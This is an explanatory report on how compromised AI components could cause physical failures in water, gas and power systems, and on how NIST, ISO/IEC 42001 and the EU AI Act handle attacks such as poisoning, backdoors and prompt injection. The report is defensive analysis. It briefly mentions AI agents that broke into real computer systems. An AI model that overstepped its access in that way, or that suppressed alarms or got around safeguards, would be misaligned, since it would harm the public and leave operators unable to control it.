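Many engineers building these systems are more optimistic, and CISA agrees that language models can help with decisions, routine work and maintenance schedules. *Grid-Agent* (2025) reports that its agents resolved several violations of grid limits at once with few interventions, and that they could explain their choices to operators. It calls the system suitable for critical infrastructure because the system tests each action in isolation before applying it and can reverse it afterwards. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) and *From Detection to Action*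 (2026) propose a similar process for industrial plants. One agent suggests a response to a fault, a simulation predicts the result, and another agent rejects unsafe plans and returns the reasons so that the first can try again.

Testing an action in simulation is better than trusting the model. But Xia's 95% result applies to any simulation that starts from the attacker's data, and software cannot reverse an overflow that has already happened. The argument for agents is stronger where all the available settings are safe and the model only has to find a good one. Joo and Kim's plant was close to that, because the model could change only one set-point and there were fixed limits on how far it could move.

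CISA's warning about safety decisions doesn't rule out such an arrangement, but it is hard to tell which decisions affect safety. At a waterworks, the chlorine dose is a routine setting that changes throughout the day, but it also keeps the water safe to drink.

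## How a wrong output becomes a physical failure

A compromised model can do physical damage only through the equipment it controls or the people who act on its advice. A model that sets the speed of a water pump might burst a pipe, depending on the safeguards between its output and the pipe. A model that sorts security alerts can't do that, though it can help hide an intruder.

### One pump at three in the morning

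Suppose a pump pushes drinking water straight into a town's pipes, and an AI model sets its speed to save electricity. The normal pressure is 5 bar, and the oldest pipes start to burst at 11 bar. (All numbers in this example are invented.) An attacker has compromised the model through false inputs, poisoned data, a backdoor, a supplier or a planted instruction. At three in the morning, when hardly anyone is using water, the model outputs a command to run the pump at full speed.

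1. The controller's fixed program caps the speed at 90%. That cap suits the breakfast peak, but at night 90% is still fast enough to burst a pipe.
2. At 7 bar, a high-pressure alarm sounds in the control room.
3. The operator on duty has about three minutes to notice the alarm, work out the cause and switch the pump back to its older control program.
4. At 9 bar, the safety instrumented system cuts the power to the motor. This is an independent protective system that brings a process to a safe state when limits are crossed.
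5. Staff restart the pump by hand at low speed and run it without the model.

Each barrier is only as independent of the AI as the plant's designers made it.

| Barrier | Independent of the AI if | Not independent if |
|---|---|---|
| Controller limits | They are fixed in the controller | The AI system can change them |
| Alarm | It compares a raw reading with a fixed threshold | A model ranks or suppresses alarms |
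| Operator | Other instruments show the true pressure | The operator sees only the model's summary |
| Safety instrumented system | It has its own sensor, logic and power switch | It shares any of these with the ordinary controls |
| Manual control | Staff have practised it recently | Only the AI system knows the current settings |

If an attacker falsifies the pressure reading, the controller, the alarm and the operator's screen may all receive a normal value of 5 bar. All three barriers then fail together, and only a safety system with its own sensor will stop the pump. AI can also be part of a barrier, and CISA warns that attackers can manipulate it to bypass safety measures as well as to cause wrong results.

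Engineers decide what a safety system should guard against through studies that list the ways a process can go wrong. They tend to treat two unrelated faults happening at once as very unlikely, but an attacker can cause both on purpose. In the 2025 SANS Institute survey, only 23% of respondents said their resilience planning brought cyber risks into these studies. Attackers can also target safety systems directly. In 2017, attackers put malware known as Triton on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, without attacking any AI.

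Even when the safety system works perfectly, the town loses its water, because the safe state for a pump is "off". Shutting the pump off protects the pipes and the people near them but not the supply. An attacker could cause an outage by repeatedly triggering the safety system.

The model could also do harm without reaching any limit. If it ran the pump at half speed during the breakfast peak, homes on high ground would lose pressure, and dirty groundwater could seep into the pipes through leaks. A safety system that responds only to high pressure would not activate.

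### False alarms, missed alarms and trust

Real faults are rare, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. For example, an AI detector might check the pump every hour, or 8,760 times a year, catching 90% of dangerous conditions and raising a false alarm in 1% of normal checks. If four dangerous conditions occurred in a year, the operator would get about 88 false alarms and three or four real ones, so only about one alarm in 25 would be genuine.

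The plant could make the detector less sensitive. If that cut false alarms to nine a year but the detector caught only half of the dangerous conditions, two would pass without warning. CISA therefore tells operators to compare a system's false positives with the number of real events, and adds that alarm errors can themselves cause needless shutdowns or accidents.

Missed alarms do more damage when operators have stopped checking for problems themselves. CISA expects that operators who rely heavily on AI will miss safety information when the AI misses it. Thapa and colleagues call this automation bias. It is older than today's AI, but they think persuasive output makes it harder for operators to judge how far to trust a system. People still help detect incidents. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports that human operators noticed 20% of the incidents in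 the latest SANS survey, while dedicated industrial detection tools found 38%.

An operator also has to respond quickly enough. Thapa and colleagues argue that the useful measure is the time from the first unsafe behaviour until someone has confirmed that the danger is contained, including the time to check the alert, interpret it, get approval and act. If those steps take five minutes at the pump, the operator adds no protection, because the pressure reaches the safety limit in three minutes.

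### Who can run a plant by hand?

The last barrier in the pump example is a person who can run the plant without the model. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026, includes a widely circulated statistic that only 15% of organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours, as The IT Nerd (2026) reported in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*.

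The coalition took it from a SANS survey published a week earlier, the subject of SANS Institute's *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026). The survey drew on 696 industrial security practitioners. As Zorz (2026) explains in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, it asked whether their critical processes could keep up safe production in manual mode, without centralised control, for more than 48 hours. The answers were:

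- fully capable: 15%
- partially capable: 34%
- did not know: 40%

That leaves 11%, most of whom presumably said no. So the survey does not show that 85% of plants would fail. Excluding "don't know" answers, a quarter of respondents said they were fully capable. The many "don't know" answers may be more worrying, because an operator can hardly rely on an untested fallback when planning.

The question also covered loss of central control from any cause, not AI failure specifically, and the answers are self-assessments. A plant that loses only its AI model may still have its ordinary automation, and operating with that is much easier than running every pump by hand. Hinton notes that the survey had seven vendor sponsors, several of which sell tools for monitoring industrial networks.

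Senior executives were far more confident. In a separate SANS survey, every leader who answered expected production to continue if the company's office IT were fully compromised. Of these, 38% expected it to continue indefinitely on isolated control systems, and 62% for a time on manual controls. The comparison is loose, because the two groups answered different questions and SANS did not say how many leaders took part. But the leaders' answers about drills give some reason to trust the practitioners more. They said IT security staff had to attend 83% of drills, while plant managers and frontline operators, who would operate the manual controls, had to attend only 58%.

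The SANS Institute's 2023 survey looks much better. It found that 56% of organisations had a documented and exercised plan for running their systems in a reduced or manual capacity during a cyber incident. Having a plan for reduced operation is easier than producing safely by hand for two days, so the difference between the results doesn't mean that manual skill collapsed in three years.

Two days may not be long enough anyway. In the 2026 survey, 31% of ransomware incidents left the facility or system down for eight to 30 days, and 11% left it down for one to three months. Replacing a poisoned model with a clean one could also be slow.

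CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI may erode the manual skills that staff need when it fails. In the SANS survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two key people would delay their response or put it at severe risk. AI need not have caused this weakness, and none of the survey's figures measures whether AI erodes skills. But AI could make the weakness worse if those people retire and nobody learns to do the work by hand.

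### Ten utilities and one model

Utilities can often help one another when one fails, but not when they all fail at once. A common-mode failure is the simultaneous failure of several systems from a shared cause, and average failure rates do not measure the risk of such an event.

Suppose ten utilities each have a 1% chance per year of a serious AI failure. The expected number of failures is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 a year, whether the utilities use ten separate systems or share one model. The chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, if the systems fail independently, but 1% if all the risk comes from a flaw in one shared model that disables every system using it.

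| | Independent systems | About half the risk shared | All the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per year | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one utility fails | 9.6% | 5.4% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 10⁻²⁰ | About 0.5% | 1% |

Sharing a model makes a year without any failure more likely, but when a failure does happen, no unaffected neighbour is left to lend crews, spare parts or electricity. Sharing even half the risk removes most of the protection against losing all ten.

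The 1% is an upper limit because the same model may receive different data at each plant, and a flaw that disables one site may do nothing at another. But neither the 1% nor the estimate that assumes independent failures is reliable when there is an attacker. Someone who finds a method that works on one utility can try it on the other nine, and with a backdoor could trigger failures at all ten in the same hour.

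Utilities that buy AI products from different vendors may still depend on the same base model, software library or weather data service without realising it. Dependence on single vendors is already common in industrial control. In the 2026 SANS survey, only 10% of respondents said they could operate indefinitely if their main automation vendor disappeared tomorrow, and 58% said they would have to stop within a year.

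Using different models reduces the risk, as the tests in the simulated nuclear control room suggested. But they can still make the same mistake if they all receive the same false reading, so the sensors and data have to differ too.

### How a failure could spread

A common-mode failure affects many systems through a single cause, while a cascade starts in one system and spreads to others. Thapa and colleagues discuss both in their review and describe several ways AI could make cascades worse.

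One path to physical failure begins with a manipulated forecast of electricity demand, which could lead a grid operator to schedule the wrong amount of generation. Protective relays, which disconnect equipment when they sense a fault or overload, might then trip, and the outage could spread to other systems that need the power. Such cascades are an old problem, but AI adds links between systems that maps of the physical connections do not show.

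Thapa and colleagues contrast physical failures that spread over hours, which gives operators time to respond, with failures that spread as fast as automated systems make decisions. They also warn that AI protective systems can amplify a disturbance. For example, if one system disconnects an overloaded line, the power shifts to nearby lines, and a second system may then disconnect those too.

There is little evidence for any of this so far. Only 23 of the sources in the review covered how failures spread between systems, compared with 157 on new attack and defence capabilities. These counts measure how much researchers have studied such cascades, not how often they happen. The review attributes the shortage of sources partly to the difficulty of observing cascades, and says only that AI "plausibly" creates new links between systems.

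In their December 2026 Carnegie paper, Pendleton and colleagues worry about the growing dependence between AI and infrastructure. Power, water and telecom operators increasingly need AI, while AI needs data centres that use power, water and telecoms. If a utility used a model in a distant data centre to plan its recovery from a blackout, it would need a working network connection to restore the electricity that the network runs on. Backup generators would help only while their fuel lasted.

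Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving fewer chances for people to step in or reverse course. They think resilience measures will become much more expensive once AI is built into the systems, and they cite several large cloud outages as evidence that concentration is risky. This is a forecast, and a utility could avoid much of the problem by keeping its older controls working. But it would have to pay for equipment and training it rarely used, and managers looking for savings may find both easy to cut.

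### Do existing safeguards limit the damage?

Engineers can answer many of these worries by pointing to existing safeguards. Controllers, sensors and people failed long before AI arrived, so plants already have interlocks (fixed rules that block dangerous combinations, such as starting a pump against a closed valve), varied equipment and manual controls. A pressure switch that cuts power at 9 bar works the same way whether the wrong speed came from a compromised model, a broken sensor or a tired operator.

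This reply is mostly right about sudden damage at a single site. If the attacker controlled the entire AI but couldn't reach the pump's safety system, that system would probably still protect the pipes.

Safeguards are much weaker against lost service, because many of them work by stopping the process. They are also weak against slow harm within normal limits, such as a chlorine dose that is slightly too low for weeks. Interlocks at one plant do not protect nine others that share its AI model, and if all ten need to run by hand, their staff will be too busy at their own plants to help each other. The practitioners' answers suggest that manual control is the least certain safeguard over long periods.

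### The record of real harm

There is no well-known case of an attack on an AI component in critical infrastructure causing physical harm. CISA's guidance presents such harm as a risk but cites no example. Thapa and colleagues illustrate their argument with an invented grid operator.

None of the closest known events is a documented case of an attack on an AI model causing a physical failure. The December 2025 attack on Polish energy producers involved real infrastructure, but Lee's account mentions no attack on an AI model. The OpenAI and Anthropic agents broke into real computer systems, but no outside attacker was involved and the agents moved no industrial equipment. The OT Cyber Coalition says that AI-enabled threats to operational technology are "no longer hypothetical", but it is referring to attackers who use AI to find weaknesses and target controllers.

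Conventional attacks do affect physical operations. In the 2026 SANS survey, 34% of respondents reported an incident in their control systems during the past year. Of those incidents, 72% involved downtime and 13% affected safety. Attackers who can already stop a plant with ransomware have little need to learn how its AI works, which may be one reason examples of attacks on AI are hard to find.

Poor records may be another. Only 13% of respondents reported full visibility across their IT and industrial systems. If the town's pipe burst, investigators would easily find the break, but they could trace it to an attack on the model only if someone had kept the model's records from that night.

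## What general AI frameworks require on security and whom they bind

A law could require a utility to protect the model and keep those records. Of the three general AI frameworks that infrastructure operators are most likely to encounter, only the EU AI Act is a law, and it covers fewer infrastructure systems than one might expect. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is voluntary, and ISO/IEC 42001 binds only organisations that choose to follow it or promise a customer that they will.

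### NIST AI RMF 1.0

NIST published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework describes seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, one of which is "secure and resilient". A secure system maintains its confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing unauthorised access and use, and a resilient one can withstand unexpected events and degrade safely when necessary. The framework lists adversarial examples (the altered inputs used in an evasion attack), data poisoning and the theft of models or training data as common security concerns.

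The practical part of the framework consists of 72 desired outcomes, called subcategories. The one on security, Measure 2.7, is a single sentence that calls for an organisation to evaluate and document the security and resilience of its AI system, but it sets no test method, type of attacker or pass mark. A water utility could satisfy it by hiring specialists to attack a copy of its dosing model for a month, or by writing a two-page memo. NIST's companion playbook suggests exercises such as red-teaming (having a team act as the attacker), but these are also optional.

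Several subcategories deal with suppliers. An operator that bought an AI pump monitor would need policies for risks from third-party software and data, a contingency plan in case a high-risk third-party system fails, and regular monitoring of any pre-trained model in the product. Two of these subcategories mention intellectual property infringement, but none mentions a tampered model or a malicious update.

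Nobody checks whether an organisation follows NIST's framework, and NIST does not issue certificates for it. A utility in New York may still have to explain why it did not follow the framework if the state's utility regulator treats it as one of the "commonly accepted" frameworks. NIST also plans a version for critical infrastructure.

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to govern its AI. The organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, assesses its AI systems against them and chooses how to treat the risks it finds. It then compares its choices with the 38 controls in the standard's Annex A and writes a statement justifying its decision to include or leave out each control.

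Some controls in Annex A would help against attacks on models, though none is specifically about such attacks. The helpful controls cover recording where data came from, testing a system before use, monitoring it in operation, keeping event logs and managing suppliers. The accompanying guidance gives data poisoning, model stealing and model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model's outputs) as examples of security threats specific to AI.

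Organisations can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, but not against NIST's framework. An outside auditor reads the organisation's documents, interviews staff and samples records to check whether the routines exist and people follow them, but does not attack the model. A utility could therefore hold a valid certificate while poisoned data made its tank-level detector accept slightly higher readings after every retraining, provided the utility had assessed the risk of poisoning and treated that risk as its own procedures required.

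The organisation also chooses which activities the certificate covers. A vendor might certify the team that makes its customer-service chatbot but not the one that makes its plant controller. Before relying on a certificate, an operator should check its scope and read the vendor's statement on the controls.

### The security text of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has the most detailed security requirement of the three, but it applies only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Article 15(5), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires such systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control:

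- manipulation of the training data (data poisoning);
- manipulation of pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning);
- inputs designed to make the model err (adversarial examples, or model evasion);
- attacks on confidentiality;
- flaws in the model.

The article sets no minimum level of resistance to attacks. A provider must state its system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but not how many attacks the system withstood in testing. Another paragraph requires the Commission to encourage ways of measuring accuracy and robustness but does not mention cybersecurity. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Nolte and colleagues compare the provisions with machine-learning research and find shortcomings that they hope standards and benchmarks will address.

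The phrase "unauthorised third parties" also fits some attackers badly. The most plausible attacker in Chen and colleagues' backdoor experiment is a dishonest forecasting company, which would be the system's provider under the Act.

Article 43 requires providers of AI systems for infrastructure to assess their own compliance through a procedure called internal control, which involves no outside body. The provider compares its quality system and technical documents with the Act's requirements, then signs a declaration that the system complies. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lists the AI systems that outside assessors can apply to examine. Apart from AI in regulated products, the only high-risk uses on the list are biometric ones, such as identifying people by their faces.

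National authorities can demand the documents later and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches of these duties. It is less clear what they will accept as proof of security. The *Article 15* page from the research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS turns the article into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests. A "yes" shows that a test took place, but the provider could have run it against a very weak attacker.

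### Which infrastructure systems count as high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI. Its second point covers systems intended as safety components in managing road traffic, running critical digital infrastructure, or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Separate product rules cover railways and aircraft.

The decisive term is "safety component", which the July amendment redefined. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidance, describes a safety component as a system whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. The amended Act excludes systems used solely for matters unrelated to safety, such as optimisation, efficiency, automation or convenience, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

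Recital 55, part of the Act's introductory explanation, is narrower. Safety components of infrastructure directly protect it or the people near it but "are not necessary in order for the system to function", according to the passage quoted in *Risk levels of AI systems*, a guide from the Austrian telecoms regulator RTR. The recital gives water pressure monitors as an example and says that components used solely for cybersecurity should not qualify.

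The European Commission published its interpretation on 19 May 2026 in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Such guidelines are not binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority (European Commission, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI*, 2026, general chapter). The draft predates the amended definition.

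According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the draft adds a condition that could exclude many smaller utilities. The organisation using the system must be a "critical entity", designated by its government under a separate EU directive on resilience. The same pressure controller could therefore be high-risk at a national gas company but not covered by this part of the Act at a small municipal one. Operators do not have to tell vendors whether they have been designated. They can instead ask for a product that meets the high-risk requirements, so a vendor may not learn of its legal duties until it reads a tender.

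### Four systems

Suppose a designated critical entity in the EU supplies both gas and electricity and uses four AI systems. The likely results are:

| System | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gas-pressure controller | Probably | Its failure could endanger people |
| Day-ahead load forecast | No | It has no direct safety function |
| Intrusion detector | No, if it serves only cybersecurity | Recital 55 excludes it |
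| Office assistant with access to plant data | No | It informs staff but does not protect the plant |

**The gas-pressure controller** sets the pressure in the pipes that supply homes. Too much pressure could cause a leak or an explosion. The controller's purpose is to run the network, so it may not qualify as a safety component by function. It also fails recital 55's test, because the network cannot operate without some form of pressure control. But its failure would endanger people, which is enough under the amended definition. A recital helps to interpret an article but cannot override it, so the controller is probably covered. The examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page include an AI system that adjusts traffic lights and is also needed to run the system it protects.

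The vendor could still argue that the controller's failure would endanger nobody, because an independent relief valve would release the excess pressure. The Commission reasons similarly about a maintenance tool for gas pipelines, which it places outside the high-risk category partly because existing safety systems keep working independently. If authorities accepted this argument for controllers, independent safeguards would exempt the AI from the Act's security requirements. That might be reasonable for accidental faults, but an attacker may disable the valve as well.

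**The load forecast** predicts the next day's electricity demand. The Commission places demand forecasting outside the category because other systems handle the core safety functions. It also excludes forecasts of grid imbalances made every 15 minutes. It accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability and electricity supply, but considers the link between the forecast and the harm too indirect.

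This leaves out some of the systems that researchers have attacked most successfully. Chao and colleagues' attack on a demand forecast is weak evidence about ordinary day-ahead forecasts, because the plan it disrupted had almost no reserve. But it shows that attacking a forecast can indirectly cause an outage.

**The intrusion detector** watches network traffic for signs of a break-in, and both recital 55 and the Commission's examples exclude it. A similar model that watches the physical process may be treated differently. The Commission includes systems that detect anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions such as stability or shutdown, but excludes systems that detect such anomalies for a human operator to check. The difference between those two examples is hard to see, and a vendor may be able to choose which one applies by how it describes the product.

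The Commission excludes a system that warns a grid control centre of coming outages, partly because a false warning would not cause an outage. That reason also overlooks the more likely attack, which is to suppress a true warning. The grid operator may have other ways to spot the problem, which is the Commission's main point, but staff who have come to rely on the warnings could miss it.

**The office assistant** summarises maintenance tickets and answers questions about plant data. The Commission's examples of excluded systems include similar tools for managing trouble tickets and looking up maintenance guides. If the underlying language model is among the most capable general-purpose models, its developer has separate duties, including adversarial testing and protecting the model against theft or tampering. Those duties do not cover what the utility lets its assistant read or do.

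The assistant's status could change without any change to the model. If the utility let the assistant set gas pressure, the assistant would have a new purpose, and its failure could endanger people. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes a system's purpose in this way becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties.

### Who has to do what

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their authority. A vendor that sells the gas-pressure controller is the provider, and the gas company is the deployer. A gas company that built its own controller would be both, because putting a system into service includes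 supplying it for one's own use.

The provider has most of the obligations. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, control training data quality, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and meet Article 15. Before selling the system, it must complete the conformity assessment and register the system. Afterwards, it must monitor the system's performance and report serious incidents.

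The deployer must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor it and stop using it if it presents a serious risk. To the extent that the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and representative. This requirement addresses the problem of using a model in a different country from the one it was trained in better than it addresses falsified sensor readings. The deployer must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months, which would help investigators after an accident. But the logs need not contain every input and output, so they may not be enough to reconstruct an attack.

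The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. If an attacker falsified a model's inputs and blacked out a city for a day, the incident might not meet that part of the definition, because the disruption was reversed. The incident would still count if it led to a death, serious harm to someone's health, or serious damage to property or the environment.

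The July amendment strengthened some duties between suppliers. When another organisation turns a system into a high-risk one, the original provider must share technical documents, disclose known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give access for testing. This would help the utility that connected its office assistant to the gas controls, unless the assistant's provider had clearly ruled out turning it into a high-risk system. In that case the utility would have a provider's duties without a right to the documents it needs to fulfil them.

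Providers of high-risk systems also need written agreements with the companies that supply their models, tools and components. Suppliers of free and open-source components other than general-purpose models are exempt. The exemption protects volunteers who publish code, but providers then have to find their own way to check the open-source libraries through which attackers often reach AI products.

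### The postponement

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union says it did so because technical standards and national authorities were late.

Systems sold before the new date get a much longer exemption. The high-risk rules apply to them only if their design later changes significantly, and the exemption covers the whole product type. If a vendor lawfully sells its first pressure controller in November 2027, it can keep selling identical ones for years without meeting Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but that deadline probably doesn't cover systems intended for a utility that operates as a private company.

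Plants keep equipment for decades, so this exemption could matter more than the 16-month delay. It also gives vendors a reason not to redesign older products, even when a redesign would make them safer. Routine retraining may not count as a significant change, especially if the vendor planned for it from the start. A model could then learn from new and possibly poisoned data while keeping its exemption.

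Not everyone thinks the amendment weakened the Act. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, says it changed the Act's schedule, not its scope. Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who believes the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*.

The amendment moved machinery out of the Act's direct requirements and required the Commission to write equivalent ones into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The security duties for makers of AI-controlled industrial machines may therefore come from that law.

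### The unfinished cybersecurity standard

Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not specify how much testing is enough. Harmonised standards, written by European standards bodies, are supposed to supply such details. Once the EU has listed a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system built to it meets the corresponding legal requirement.

The standard for Article 15(5), CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, is still a draft. It went out for comment on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late, and is listed for publication on 12 January 2027. If it is published then, providers will have less than eleven months to apply it before the duties begin. CEN's more general standard on quality management, *EN 18286*, is further along and completed its formal approval stage in June.

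The draft is much more specific than the Act. For each of the five kinds of attack or weakness in Article 15(5), it has separate clauses on prevention, detection, response, resolution and control. It also requires tests of resistance to poisoning and adversarial inputs, with clauses on what the tester assumes the attacker knows and on what counts as a pass. A provider that tested its controller only against an attacker with no knowledge of the model would at least have to address that assumption in its documentation. The draft has about a page on threats to generative AI, including language models.

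The draft also lets providers use an alternative where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", as long as they justify it in the technical documentation. CEN and CENELEC state that the draft does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks, which accurately reflects the current state of defences.

Publishing standards faster may lower their quality somewhat. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional procedure for AI standards that skips the final vote if members approve a draft at the comment stage. Comments on the draft are then left for the next version. If the cybersecurity standard follows this procedure, its first edition could contain problems that reviewers have already pointed out.

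Under the July amendment, a high-risk system that meets the cybersecurity requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on products with digital parts, also counts as meeting those of Article 15. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but protection against poisoning and evasion then depends on how thoroughly assessments under the Cyber Resilience Act cover those attacks.

### Attacks the frameworks name

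The table shows how the three frameworks address the attack types in NIST's vocabulary, plus one that matters for agents. "Named" means the text uses the term or a plain equivalent. "Implied" means a broader phrase about threats, suppliers or use would cover the attack. "Absent" means only a general call for security or oversight could cover it. The EU column refers to Article 15(5), and the ISO/IEC 42001 column includes the standard's guidance on its controls.

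| Attack | NIST AI RMF 1.0 | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Named | Implied | Named |
| Data poisoning | Named | Named | Named |
| Backdoor | Implied | Implied | Implied |
| Prompt injection | Implied | Implied | Implied |
| Supply-chain attack | Implied | Implied | Named for pre-trained components only |
| Privacy breach | Named | Named | Named |
| Abuse | Named | Implied | Implied |
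| Tricking an agent into misusing its permissions | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The last row probably reflects the texts' dates of 2023 and 2024, before companies used agents widely. NIST named prompt injection in a 2024 supplement on generative AI, and the draft European standard could fill part of the gap in the Act. Even when one of these documents mentions a threat, that is weak evidence of protection against it. NIST names data poisoning but doesn't require any measures against it. The EU requires such measures, but not for load forecasting. A researcher's line-by-line audit has since scored the frameworks in more detail.

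### Did the frameworks ever set out to do this?

Defenders of these documents can reply that critics are judging them by the wrong purpose. NIST wrote its framework for organisations of every size and sector, and a fixed security test that suited a power grid would make little sense for a film recommendation service. For ordinary protections, the framework refers readers to NIST's separate cybersecurity guidance. Organisations can similarly combine ISO/IEC 42001 with ISO/IEC 27001, the established information security standard.

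The EU AI Act largely aims to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, so it concentrates on systems that could harm them directly. Excluding intrusion detectors also avoids expensive paperwork that could discourage utilities from installing them. The draft European standard covers weaknesses specific to AI and explicitly leaves conventional cybersecurity to other rules. Providers can apply it voluntarily to systems that are not high-risk.

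This is a good answer to the complaint that the frameworks include little on passwords, remote access or network design, but it is less convincing for the load forecast. Conventional security rules may protect the server that runs the forecast, but the weather data in Chao and colleagues' attack came from outside the utility, and an attacker can add a poisoned training record through a legitimate account. If the AI Act leaves the forecast to infrastructure rules, those rules have to protect the model and its data too.

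## What a line-by-line audit of three AI frameworks found

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) reports that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework "fails to address 69.23 percent of identified risks". This figure is the share of the researchers' own criticisms of the framework that they rated as serious. It does not measure how many attacks would succeed against an organisation that followed the framework, and the criticisms are more useful than the scores calculated from them.

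The paper's summary begins with AI in critical infrastructure, but of the three documents it examines, a utility is likely to encounter only NIST's framework, which the researchers read together with its Playbook of suggested actions. The others are:

- **ALTAI**, the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, a voluntary checklist from 2020 that developers use to assess their own systems. It predates the EU AI Act, so its results say nothing about the Act's security requirements.
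- **The AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit** from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. It deals with personal data, which a utility has in its billing records but not in the pressure readings from a water main.

### How the researchers worked

Between May 2023 and May 2024, five researchers separately read each document line by line. They recorded a "security concern" wherever following the text as written could weaken security, for instance by exposing sensitive data. They then compared their lists, dropped concerns they could not agree on, and sorted the remaining 136 by root cause.

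| Root cause | NIST | ALTAI | ICO toolkit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-defined process | 32 | 19 | 9 | 60 |
| Ambiguous specification | 20 | 5 | 8 | 33 |
| Data vulnerability | 16 | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| Unenforceable security control | 10 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Total | 78 | 28 | 30 | 136 |

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* gives examples of each:

- **Under-defined process:** NIST's text doesn't explain when a third-party system "exceeds risk tolerances", so an organisation may keep using it for too long.
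- **Ambiguous specification:** NIST's text uses the term "acceptable limits" without defining it.
- **Data vulnerability:** The ICO toolkit suggests that organisations map where their data goes, but does not require it.
- **Unenforceable security control:** NIST's text calls for "regular tracking" of how people and AI interact, but gives no frequency or method.

These categories overlap. "Exceeds risk tolerances" could equally be classed as an ambiguous specification, and some of the paper's scores depend on how the researchers sorted such cases.

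The researchers mostly agreed on which passages raised a concern. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.88 for NIST, 0.84 for the ICO toolkit and 0.90 for ALTAI, all above the usual threshold of 0.8. The paper's main results also depend on the researchers' ratings of how likely and how severe each concern was, but it gives no agreement score for those ratings.

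Four outside experts then checked some of the findings, mainly the more serious ones, in a survey that took about an hour on average. They could confirm a concern from experience, call it plausible or reject it. A finding needed support from three of the four. They rejected nine concerns about NIST's framework, two about the ICO toolkit and one about ALTAI. Madhavan and colleagues do not say how many concerns the experts saw, so readers cannot calculate a rejection rate.

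The totals may also include some concerns that were rejected. For example, the ICO toolkit's two "unenforceable" controls include advice to consult a data protection officer, but the researchers later accepted that this was enforceable if the organisation documented the consultation.

### From ratings to scores

Each concern gets a risk score:

risk score = probability × severity

Probability runs from 1 (unlikely) to 5 (frequent), and severity from 1 (negligible) to 4 (catastrophic). A concern rated "likely" (4) and "critical" (3) therefore scores 12 out of a possible 20. Four indices build on these ratings:

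- **Risk Severity Index** = sum of all risk scores ÷ number of concerns
- **Root Cause Vulnerability Score** for one cause = sum of that cause's risk scores ÷ sum of all risk scores
- **Attack Vector Potential Index** = for each cause, its share of the concerns × its Root Cause Vulnerability Score, added up over all causes
- **Compliance-Security Gap Percentage** = concerns rated high or extremely high ÷ all concerns × 100

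The published results are:

| Index | NIST | ALTAI | ICO toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Severity Index | 10.54 | 9.21 | 10.10 |
| Root Cause Vulnerability Score (average) | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Attack Vector Potential Index | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Compliance-Security Gap | 69.23% | 75.00% | 80.00% |

The three documents have similar scores on the Risk Severity Index, which is a simple average and so ignores how many concerns a document has. The other indices have bigger problems.

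### The 69%, 75% and 80% gaps

The gap formula counts every concern rated high or extremely high as "unaddressed", but the researchers never checked which risks a framework addressed. Everything on their list is a criticism, so the percentage only shows the share of criticisms they considered serious.

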